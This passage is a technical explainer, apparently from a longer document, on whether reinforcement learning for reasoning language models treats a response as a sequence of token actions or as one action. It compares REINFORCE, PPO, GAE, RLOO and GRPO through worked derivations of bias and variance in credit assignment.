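# Extended Reasoning in Language Models as Sequential Actions or as One Action

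## The two models and the terms they share

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. Researchers call the working a chain of thought, or a trace. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, and a program or a second model scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the reasoning model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer.

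Researchers describe this process in two ways. The *sequential model* treats each token, or each larger step, as a separate action, so a trace is a series of decisions, like the moves in a chess game. The *single-action model* treats the whole response, including the trace and the answer, as one action with one reward. Both models can describe the same text from the same network. They differ in what they imply a trainer should try to measure within a response, such as whether line forty deserves the same credit as line four, or whether it makes sense to go back to line forty and try again from there.

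### How a model writes a response, and when the score arrives

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, the network computes one number $z_{t,v}$ for every entry $v$ in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y_t = v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v}/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_{t,u}/\tau)}$$

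Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $\tau$ the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The sampler draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop stops when the sampler draws an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. This loop produces both the trace and the answer, with the answer last.

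The outcome reward arrives at the end because there is nothing to check before then. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer; for a coding problem, it runs the finished code against tests. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard reward for such tasks, which is 1 if the response's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward also comes at the end in tasks where quality is a matter of degree. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) trains a summarizer with a reward based on the probability, according to a classifier, that the source article supports the summary. Because the classifier was trained on complete utterances and requires grammatical input, the reward is zero on every token except the end-of-sequence token.

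A response cut off by the length limit never reaches that token. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), learned reward models score such responses unpredictably. The remedy it describes is to score only the responses that end properly and penalize the rest.

### Policy, value, advantage

Most reinforcement learning terms carry over to text. The *policy*, here the language model, is a function that takes a *state* (the current situation) and returns a probability for each available *action*. A *reward* is a number received after an action, and the *return* from a given point is the sum of all rewards from there on. The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from that state under the current policy. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a state is the probability that the model will answer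 correctly from there.

The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the expected return after taking it, $Q(s,a)$, and the value of the state before it:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem on 25% of its attempts. On one attempt it makes a substitution early on, and from that point 60% of continuations would reach the right answer. A few lines later it drops a minus sign, and the chance falls to 10%. The final answer is wrong, so the response scores 0, but the substitution had an advantage of +0.35 and the dropped sign had an advantage of −0.50.

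The trainer, however, has only the reward of 0, not the intermediate percentages. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each part of a response contributed to its reward, which is hard without those percentages. One option is to estimate them. Another, which takes less compute, is *uniform credit*, which gives every token of a response the same advantage, computed from the outcome reward. In the example, the substitution and the dropped sign would both receive about −0.25, the response's score minus the usual success rate.

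That usual success rate is an example of a *baseline*, a number that the trainer subtracts from the reward before using it. A baseline must not depend on the action being evaluated. Subtracting it makes training respond to how much better an attempt did than expected, so a reward of 1 counts for more on a nearly hopeless problem than on an easy one.

### The formal definitions

The sequential model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard formalism for decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next. The single-action model is a *contextual bandit*, named after the one-armed bandit: a context appears, the player picks an arm, a payoff comes back and the game is over. Liu and colleagues set the two side by side under the names "token-level MDP" and "response-level MDP". Writing $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary, $y = (y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for the full response and $R(x,y)$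 for its outcome reward, the definitions are:

| | Sequential model | Single-action model |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, the prompt plus the text so far | $s = x$, the prompt |
| Action | the next token, $y_t \in \mathcal{V}$ | the whole response, $y$ |
| Transition | append the token: $s_{t+1} = (x, y_{<t}, y_t)$ | none; the episode ends |
| Reward | 0 until the last token, then $R(x,y)$ | $R(x,y)$ |
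| Number of actions | $T$, often thousands | 1 |
| Discount factor | $\gamma = 1$ | plays no role |

The transition row is unusual for reinforcement learning because the current text and the appended token fully determine the next state, whereas a robot's push does not fully determine where a cup ends up. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the randomness therefore comes from the policy. A trainer can also restore any earlier state exactly by feeding the first part of the response back in.

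In most reinforcement learning, a reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. This keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end. Responses do end, and Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma$ to 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward for a correct answer after 5,000 tokens would be worth less than 1% of its full value at the first token, so training would in effect favor shorter responses. Yang and colleagues think this might be worth exploring as a deliberate way to control length. Lambert sees no principled reason to discount early tokens when the reward is for the response as a whole.

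It is tempting to read the two columns as two different kinds of machine, one of which picks tokens while the other picks entire essays. No machine could do the second thing directly. The models in the Llama 3 family have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{5000}$ different responses of 1,000 tokens. What makes the single-action model usable is that the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so that

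$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The left side is the log-probability of one big action, and the right side is the sum of the log-probabilities of $T$ small ones. The network computes the right side in either case. A trainer who adopts the single-action model still samples token by token and propagates gradients through every token, and treats the tokens as one action only in the bookkeeping.

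A response can also be divided into units larger than a token but smaller than the whole. A *step* is a unit of reasoning, typically a line or a sentence of a derivation. Some developers train *process reward models* to score steps. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, had people label each reasoning step in a large set of mathematical solutions. A *segment* is any stretch of tokens that a researcher marks off by rule, such as every 500 tokens or everything up to the next blank line. A *turn* is everything the model writes between two outside inputs, such as a user's message or a tool's output.

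Unlike the smaller units, a turn is followed by text that the model did not write, such as search results, so appending the model's own tokens no longer determines the next state. Lambert treats tool calls and web browsing as distinct sequential decisions, and expects that discounting may become relevant again there. When a model reasons without outside input, the choice of unit is much freer, which is a large part of why the question remains open.

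### The algorithms

The main training algorithms all raise or lower the log-probability of what the language model sampled, in proportion to an estimate of its advantage. The source of that estimate usually indicates which of the two models the algorithm reflects. The formulas below follow Lambert, with small changes of notation.

**REINFORCE**, which Williams introduced in 1992, is the oldest and simplest. With $J$ for the expected reward, $G_t$ for the return from token $t$ onward and $b$ for the baseline, its gradient is

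$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Subtracting the baseline does not bias the result. For a fixed state, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the possible tokens is $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and multiplying it by the baseline still gives zero. Subtracting the baseline also reduces the noise in the estimate, which matters a lot when rewards are all 0s and 1s and the trainer has only a handful of samples.

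REINFORCE applies to both models. If the only reward comes at the end, $G_t$ equals $R(x,y)$ at every token. If the baseline also depends only on the prompt, the sum over tokens simplifies to $(R - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the gradient for a bandit whose single action is the whole output $y$. The two models' gradients are then equal in expectation.

**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** lets a trainer take several update steps on one batch of samples. After the first step the policy has changed, so the samples come from a slightly outdated version of it. PPO corrects for this with an *importance ratio*, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, and it limits how far that ratio can drive an update:

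$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops updating on a token with a positive advantage once the token's probability is more than 20% above its value at sampling time, and on a token with a negative advantage once the probability is more than 20% below that value. In all other cases, PPO behaves like an ordinary policy gradient.

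The advantage $A_t$ comes from a *critic*, a second network that estimates the value of a partial response. For language models, the critic is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer outputs a single number at each token instead of a distribution over the vocabulary. PPO in this form reflects the sequential model because it needs a separate value for every prefix and gives every token its own advantage.

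**Generalized advantage estimation (GAE)** is the usual way to turn the critic's values into advantages. It starts from the surprise at each token, the change in estimated value plus any reward, and adds up the surprises that follow with shrinking weights:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate surprise counts. In the algebra example, a perfect critic would then give the substitution +0.35 and the dropped sign −0.50, which are their true advantages. A poor critic would give meaningless estimates, because every estimate before the last token depends only on the critic's own predictions.

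At $\lambda = 1$ (and $\gamma = 1$) the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R(x,y) - V(s_t)$, the actual outcome minus the critic's estimate at that point. The substitution would now get −0.25 and the dropped sign −0.60. The substitution was a good step, but it is penalized on this attempt because of a later mistake, and only averaging over many attempts corrects this. Errors in the critic no longer bias the training gradient, but the estimates are noisy.

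Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default for language models. On a long trace, this value relies on the critic much more than its closeness to 1 suggests. A surprise 100 tokens later enters with weight $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so the outcome of a 5,000-token response has practically no direct effect on the credit given to its opening lines. Any information about success or failure in that credit comes from the critic. GAE reflects the sequential model except in one degenerate case. At $\lambda = 1$, a critic that saw only the prompt would give every token the same credit, $R(x,y) - V(x)$.

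**REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)** does without a critic. The trainer samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne k} R_i$$

A response never contributes to its own baseline, so the gradient stays unbiased. Each response gets one advantage that all its tokens share, which directly implements the single-action model.

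**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and later used for its reasoning model R1, also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the mean of the whole group of $G$ responses and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one of four responses is correct, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1/3. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 and −0.25, and then divides by the standard deviation of 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its advantages are exactly RLOO's times $(G-1)/G$, here three quarters. The division gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much the model should learn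 from a problem it rarely solves.

GRPO's advantage reflects the single-action model, but the rest of the algorithm mixes the two models. It usually applies PPO's importance ratio and clipping to each token separately, so two tokens with the same advantage can still receive different updates. The standard version also averages over the length of each response. In Lambert's example, a 4-token and a 7-token response have equal advantage, but each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one. A strict single-action gradient does not divide by length, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. GRPO can also use step rewards, in which case it follows the sequential model and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow.

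### A bandit with a critic

Mixtures of this kind go back to the beginning of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) places the early methods at "an unusual intersection between contextual bandits and RL". The reward model learned from whole responses, as it would in a bandit problem. The optimizer then applied the reward model's score at the last token and trained a value function over all the tokens before it.

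InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models whose training recipe ChatGPT inherited, is the best-known case of the single-action model. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the setup as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt" and expects a response. The environment then returns a reward and the episode ends.

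The training used PPO, following earlier work on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues. The developers initialized the value function from the reward model, gave it 6 billion parameters whatever the size of the policy, and estimated advantages by GAE with no discount. Their account of the method does not call the value function a per-token critic, but the use of GAE implies that it is one. GAE adds up differences between the values of successive states, and a true bandit has only one state. Lambert describes PPO for language models as estimating value per token, as do Rafailov and colleagues.

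The InstructGPT team also added a penalty at each token for drifting away from the model they had started from, so the reward was not strictly zero before the end. Even this has two readings. In the paper's formula for the training objective, the penalty is a single term for the whole response,

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$, which the team set to 0.02, fixes the strength of the penalty. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the term splits into one piece per token, and the software can charge each piece where it arises. Roit and colleagues later wrote their summarizer's reward in that second form from the start, as a small charge on every token plus the classifier's score on the last.

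A team can use a bandit's reward together with a per-token value function, or critic, without error. The word "bandit" in the InstructGPT paper describes where the reward comes from, and the critic spreads that reward over the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues call the combination "an interesting contradiction", which seems a little strong. The practical question is whether the critic is useful enough to justify training a second network, which for InstructGPT had 6 billion parameters. InstructGPT's responses were limited to 1,000 tokens, and a trace today can be many times longer, which makes accurate credit assignment both more valuable and harder.

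Direct preference optimization, which appeared in 2023, needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model, and its derivation treats the whole response as one arm of a bandit. Rafailov and colleagues rederived it for the sequential model a year later, but at about the same time other researchers were arguing that ordinary policy-gradient training should also treat the response as one action.

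## What can be proved about the two training updates

For the plain policy gradient, a few lines of algebra show that the two models give the same update if the only reward comes at the end of the response and the baseline depends only on the prompt. The choice between them starts to matter when steps earn their own rewards, or when the trainer estimates how well a half-written response is going.

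### One reward at the end

In the single-action model, the expected reward for a prompt $x$ is a sum over every possible response, and only the probabilities in that sum depend on the weights. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second step uses the rule that the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity. The right side is now an average over responses that the model itself would write, so a trainer can estimate it from samples. Let $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the change in the weights that makes token $t$ more likely. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, one sampled response gives the estimate

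$$\hat g_{\text{single}} = R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

The sequential model instead multiplies each $u_t$ by the rewards from that token onward:

$$\hat g_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k\Big) u_t$$

With one terminal reward, $r_1$ to $r_{T-1}$ are zero and $r_T = R(x,y)$. The inner sum therefore equals $R(x,y)$ no matter which token it starts from. Factoring $R(x,y)$ out of the outer sum gives $\hat g_{\text{single}}$.

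The two estimates agree on every sampled response, not just on average. Two training runs that started from the same weights and drew the same samples would therefore produce the same network, whether they treated each response as one action or as a sequence of actions. The estimates still agree after subtracting a baseline $b(x)$, because $R - b(x)$ replaces $R$ in both formulas. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) makes the same connection for the objective. It writes out the token-level MDP in full and shows that the MDP's expected sum of rewards equals the expected reward of the response.

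This result does not cover many of the algorithms in use. A critic breaks the identity because its baseline changes from prefix to prefix. A discount factor below 1 also breaks it, and samples from an outdated policy can, since the two models lead to different importance ratios. Where the result applies, the identity is exact, and researchers start from it when they call the sequential model with a single terminal reward a "degenerate" MDP.

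### Rewards along the way

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, got this point wrong and later corrected himself. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview about the Go program AlphaGo, he said that language-model trainers treat the whole sequence as one action, so $T$ is 1, and that splitting it into many actions would magnify the variance of the gradient. In the raw transcript, when the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asks whether the distinction is just semantic, Jang replies that it is an important implementation detail, tries to derive it, and stops with "I'm actually not confident in what I just said."

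Jang corrected his earlier account in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* on 19 May 2026. With one terminal reward, the estimates are identical, as above. With a reward for each token or step, they differ, but in the opposite direction from the one he had described.

To see why, write the single-action estimate with step rewards. It multiplies the total reward by the sum of all the $u_t$, so it contains every product $r_k u_t$, including those where the reward came before the token. The sequential estimate leaves those out. The difference between the two is

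$$\hat g_{\text{single}} - \hat g_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k<t} r_k\, u_t$$

Every term in it, a product of $u_t$ and an earlier reward $r_k$, averages to zero. Fixing the text before token $t$ also fixes $r_k$, while $u_t$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens, by the same argument that shows baselines leave the average update unchanged. The product therefore averages to zero after every prefix, and so overall. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) includes this step in its derivation of REINFORCE. A token cannot affect a reward the model has already received, so these terms add noise to the update but no information.

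Treating a response as one action can make the gradient estimate noisier. Suppose a response has $T$ independent steps, one shared logit gives each step a probability of 1/2 of being right, and each right step earns a reward of 1. Both updates subtract a baseline of 1/2 from each reward they count. Both estimates then average $T/4$, but the single-action estimate has a variance of $T(T-1)/8$, while the sequential estimate has a variance of $T(T-1)/32$. For 100 steps, the mean is 25 and the standard deviations are about 35 and 18. Much of the extra noise in the single-action estimate comes from crediting steps for rewards earned before them. For example, training can reinforce a wrong ninetieth step because the first 89 went well.

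*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rougher estimate that treats each token separately. Dropping past rewards removes about half of the reward noise on average, because early tokens have nearly all the rewards ahead of them and late tokens have few.

Leaving out past rewards usually reduces the variance of the update, but not always. A past reward acts as a baseline for later tokens, and occasionally it is a good one. Suppose every response loses half a point on its first token and then earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The total reward averages zero, while the reward still to come averages one half, so a trainer with no other baseline would get a less noisy update by keeping the past penalty.

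Even if step rewards favor the sequential model, few laboratories use them. Jang says this is because they are hard to get right. Whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests depends on the finished response, and scores for individual tokens are often misspecified. He thinks good step rewards would help a great deal.

### The square of the length

Jang did not withdraw the claim that variance can grow with the square of the length. He withdrew the claim that treating the response as one action avoids it. For a single terminal reward, treating the gradient as a single number for simplicity, the variance of the estimate is

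$$\text{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t} u_t\Big) = \sum_{t} \text{Var}(R\,u_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \text{Cov}(R\,u_i,\, R\,u_j)$$

A response of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 variances in the first sum and 499,500 covariances in the second. If the covariances are positive and of similar size, the total grows as $T^2$. Calling the whole response one action does not change the formula for the estimate, so all of these terms remain. *COPC* (2026), a paper on training with samples from older policies, proves the same split for full gradient vectors without assuming that tokens are independent.

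For the pass-or-fail rewards in Jang's first case, this worst case is too pessimistic. The product $u_i \cdot u_j$ averages to zero for different tokens, again because the later vector averages to zero given everything before it. The sum of the $u_t$ therefore spreads out like a random walk, as Li and colleagues describe it, and its average squared length is the sum of the average squared lengths of the individual $u_t$. Multiplying the sum by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot make it longer. If no $u_t$ has length greater than $B$, the variance is at most $B^2 T$, a bound that grows linearly with the length of the response.

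Quadratic growth requires an additional condition, and rewards that accumulate along the response are enough. In the example with $T$ steps, they make the variance quadratic under both models, and the sequential model only makes the constant smaller. Using old samples without an exact correction can also produce quadratic growth.

Even linear growth is a problem. On the podcast, Jang imagined two evenly matched Go programs playing 100 games of 300 moves each, with one winning 51 to 49 because of a single unusually good move. Reinforcing every move made by the winner of each game would reinforce about 15,000 moves, only one of which is worth learning from.

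### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

Suppose that every token in a trace has a true reward that nobody can observe, and the trainer sees only the total. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the trainer can still estimate the correct gradient without bias. The paper calls this result the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem.

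The proof takes the argument for dropping past rewards and runs it backwards. It starts from the sequential gradient, which multiplies $u_t$ by the expected true reward from token $t$ onward. Next it adds all the rewards earned before $t$. The prefix fixes those, so on average the addition contributes nothing. But past rewards plus expected future rewards make up the expected total for a response that begins with this prefix and this token, and totals are exactly what the trainer can observe. With $y'$ for such a response (and no discounting, although the theorem allows it), the gradient becomes

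$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y') \,\big|\, y'_{\le t} = y_{\le t}\big]\; u_t\right]$$

Estimating the inner expectation directly would require sampling many continuations from every token. The last step in the argument replaces this average with the reward of the sampled response $y$, which is itself one such continuation. This gives the formula with the same reward at every token, which is the core of RLOO and GRPO.

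He and colleagues conclude that these algorithms, along with PPO, have "the capability of token-level modeling". They define this to mean only that the gradient estimate is unbiased, which is not a claim about credit assignment. A trainer who gives all 5,000 tokens of a response the same number meets the definition. He and colleagues find the result somewhat counterintuitive.

The theorem's main assumption is that the response's reward equals the sum of the true token rewards. If a solution contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out, the final answer is right and the outcome reward is 1, but someone grading each step would have taken points off. The outcome reward is then not the sum of the step rewards, so the theorem does not imply that training on it will discourage the errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that faulty steps can lead to correct answers. They advise adding any available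 checks on the steps to the response's total score, which is sensible but still requires someone to check the steps.

The proof also holds only for samples from the current model, and it covers only the core formulas of the algorithms. Within one prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation acts like a change of learning rate, a comparison made by He et al. Across prompts it does not, because the division weights prompts differently. PPO is unbiased only if its critic is accurate or $\lambda$ is 1.

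Even when all the assumptions hold, an unbiased estimate can be very noisy. He and colleagues write that using one response in place of the average leaves "an apparent margin of error", and they do not think that uniform credit is the best a trainer can do. A second theorem in the same paper shows that the exact advantage of token $t$ is the expected total after the token minus the expected total before it. He and colleagues expect methods that estimate this difference well to train faster. Two candidates are PPO with a well-initialized critic and their own algorithm, TRePO, which samples extra continuations from points inside the response. They report no experiments with TRePO. The title's "all you need" is true of the average gradient but does not cover how many samples it takes to get near that average.

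### Bias and variance in a two-way choice

A problem with a single decision can show the harm from both noise and bias. A model's first step is A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, where $p$ is set by one logit $\theta$ and starts at 1/2. The model succeeds with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so the expected reward is $0.1 + 0.8p$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $0.8\,p(1-p)$, so the true gradient at $p = 1/2$ is 0.2.

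For a choice between two options at even odds, $u$ is +0.5 when the model picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. With uniform credit and a baseline of 0.5, the average success rate, the estimate is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ if the model picks A and succeeds. If it picks B and fails, the estimate is $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = 0.25$. These two cases make up 90% of responses. In the other 10%, A fails or B succeeds, and the estimate is −0.25, which pushes the logit the wrong way. The estimate has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0225.

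Exact step advantages remove luck from the gradient estimate. The value is 0.5 before the step, 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. The estimate is 0.2 whether A or B is sampled, so it has no variance. Its mean matches that of the outcome-reward estimate because, as Han and Hu point out, the outcome reward can always replace the exact advantage without changing the expected gradient.

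Suppose a critic replaces the exact values and outputs 0.5 after either A or B. This is right on average, since half of all responses succeed. But if the trainer relies entirely on the critic ($\lambda = 0$), both advantages are zero and the model never learns to prefer A.

| How the trainer scores the first step | Mean gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, no baseline | 0.2 | 0.085 |
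| Outcome reward minus 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0225 |
| Exact advantage | 0.2 | 0 |
| Critic that outputs 0.5 after A and after B | 0 | 0 |
| Critic that outputs 0.7 after A and 0.3 after B | 0.1 | 0 |

The last row shows a more realistic case, in which the critic captures part of the difference. Its estimate is always off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01. Uniform credit has an expected squared error of 0.0225 with one response and 0.01125 with two, so the critic is more accurate in both cases. With three responses, the error of uniform credit falls to 0.0075, and it becomes more accurate than the critic. More samples reduce variance but not bias, so whether a mediocre critic is worth using depends partly on how many responses per prompt a trainer can generate.

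The example favors uniform credit in one respect, because every token in it matters. Suppose the model also writes 1,000 filler tokens, each an even choice between two synonyms with its own logit and no effect on success. Their exact advantages are zero. Uniform credit gives each of their logits a random update of +0.25 or −0.25, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.0625. Together the fillers contribute a variance of 62.5, while the one choice that matters still contributes 0.0225. In this toy problem, the noise would only change which synonyms the model prefers. In a real network, the tokens share weights, so the noise also affects the model's other choices.

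Trainers can usually choose an update between the two extremes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* presents the total return, the advantage and the critic's one-step surprise as alternative multipliers in the same update, with different amounts of bias and variance. Adjusting the parameter $\lambda$ in GAE moves the update between them, as *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) notes. In the example, suppose the outcome arrives 100 tokens after the choice and the uninformative critic keeps predicting 0.5 until then. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the mean gradient is $0.2 \times 0.95^{100}$, or about 0.001, which points in the right direction but is too small to be much use.

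Accepting some bias can still be worthwhile when rewards are frequent and informative. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which a stronger teacher model scores every token that a student model writes. A trainer can multiply each token gradient $u_t$ by all the rewards or by only that token's reward. The second option is biased because it ignores how a token affects what comes later, but its worst-case variance bound grows as $T^2$ rather than $T^4$. The larger bound comes from squaring the product of a sum of $T$ rewards and a sum of $T$ token gradients. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual variance may be lower.

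Fu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which a small network moved a point along a line toward a target. They varied how much weight each action gave to later rewards. The network learned to move toward the target under all three random seeds when it used only the immediate reward. When all future rewards had full weight, the point often drifted and settled in the wrong place, and in several runs the variance stayed at least ten times higher. Using only the immediate reward requires a teacher's score at each step. If the only reward were for the final answer, every token except the last would receive no learning signal.

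Variance also visibly affects full-size training, even between methods with practically the same expected gradient. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With the usual group-average baselines, training went well for hundreds of steps, then the gradient suddenly surged and scores collapsed. To prevent this, they used a baseline that changes with the position in the response. At each position, it averages the group's rewards but gives more weight to responses whose token gradients have been large so far, because those contribute most of the noise. This baseline needs neither a critic nor step rewards.

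At its best point in training, the resulting model scored 30.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. The method did about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32. It is less clear that the gain came from varying the baseline by position. A baseline weighted the same way, but with one value for the whole response, reached 30.1%, although its training later became unstable. The gap was wider in an experiment on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which could also run Python code. The scores there were 28.1% and 21.2%.

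### Step advantages add up to the outcome

The exact advantages of the steps in a response have a simple relation to its reward. When appending text is the only thing that changes the state and the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Add these up over a whole response and every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive:

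$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, y_t) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In one trace, the first step is a mistake, which lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. The model then corrects the mistake, which raises the chance to 0.9, and a last step completes the correct answer.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Exact advantage | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
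| Mistake | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Correction | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Final step | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Sum | | | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The exact advantages divide the surplus of 0.5 among the steps. Uniform credit gives each step the entire surplus, so training on this sample makes the mistake more likely. Other samples correct this, because the model fails 80% of the time after the mistake, and the mistake then receives −0.5. The mistake's average credit is $0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.3$, which equals its exact advantage.

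Uniform credit is noisy because every step receives $R - V(x)$, which is the sum of its own advantage and those of all the other steps. The mistake, for example, receives its own −0.3 plus +0.8 that belongs to the correction and the final step. Training has to average out the contributions of the other steps, and a longer trace has more of them.

The exact advantages are also limited in size. Each one averages to zero given the text before it, so they are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The advantages in a trace sum to $R - V(x)$, which has a variance of 0.25 when the reward is 0 or 1 and the model solves the problem half the time. The squared advantages in a trace must therefore add up to 0.25 when averaged over many traces, however many tokens each trace contains. In the example trace they add up to 0.59, which is above average. For a trace of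 5,000 tokens, a total of 0.25 means a typical advantage (the root mean square) of about 0.007, while uniform credit gives each token 0.5 or −0.5. The limit is consistent with a few tokens having large advantages and the rest almost none, or with all of them having tiny ones.

All of this assumes that the model writes every token after the prompt. *Skill or Luck?* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, uses a lottery to show what changes when that isn't true. A player's return depends on the numbers picked and the numbers drawn, and the player controls only the picks. The sum of advantages equals the whole difference between the return and its starting value only when there is no draw. In a trace that includes web searches, a lucky search result can raise the chance of success, and uniform credit rewards the model's own tokens for that increase even though they didn't cause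 it.

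## How much harder it is to learn from outcomes than from steps

The variance of an update measures how noisy one method is. Learning theorists study how many scored responses any method would need to find a good policy, and how much computation it would need. Published results range from about as many responses as with step rewards to exponentially more, mostly because they make different assumptions.

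A combination lock shows the extremes of learning from outcomes and learning from steps. Twenty dials with ten digits each allow $10^{20}$ combinations, and someone who learns only whether the lock opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, ten tries are enough. Setting all the dials to 0, then all to 1, and so on up to 8 reveals every digit, and the tenth try opens the lock.

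### An early comparison

In April 2024, before reasoning models were common, Zhong, Shan and colleagues made a similar comparison for text in *DPO Meets PPO*. They assume an ideal policy $\pi^*$ and define the reward for a token as the log-probability that $\pi^*$ gives it. The reward for a response is the sum of its token rewards, $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$. The learner can submit any response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$ tokens, and its goal is to find the response with the highest probability under $\pi^*$. At least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more, with $\xi$ much smaller than $H$.

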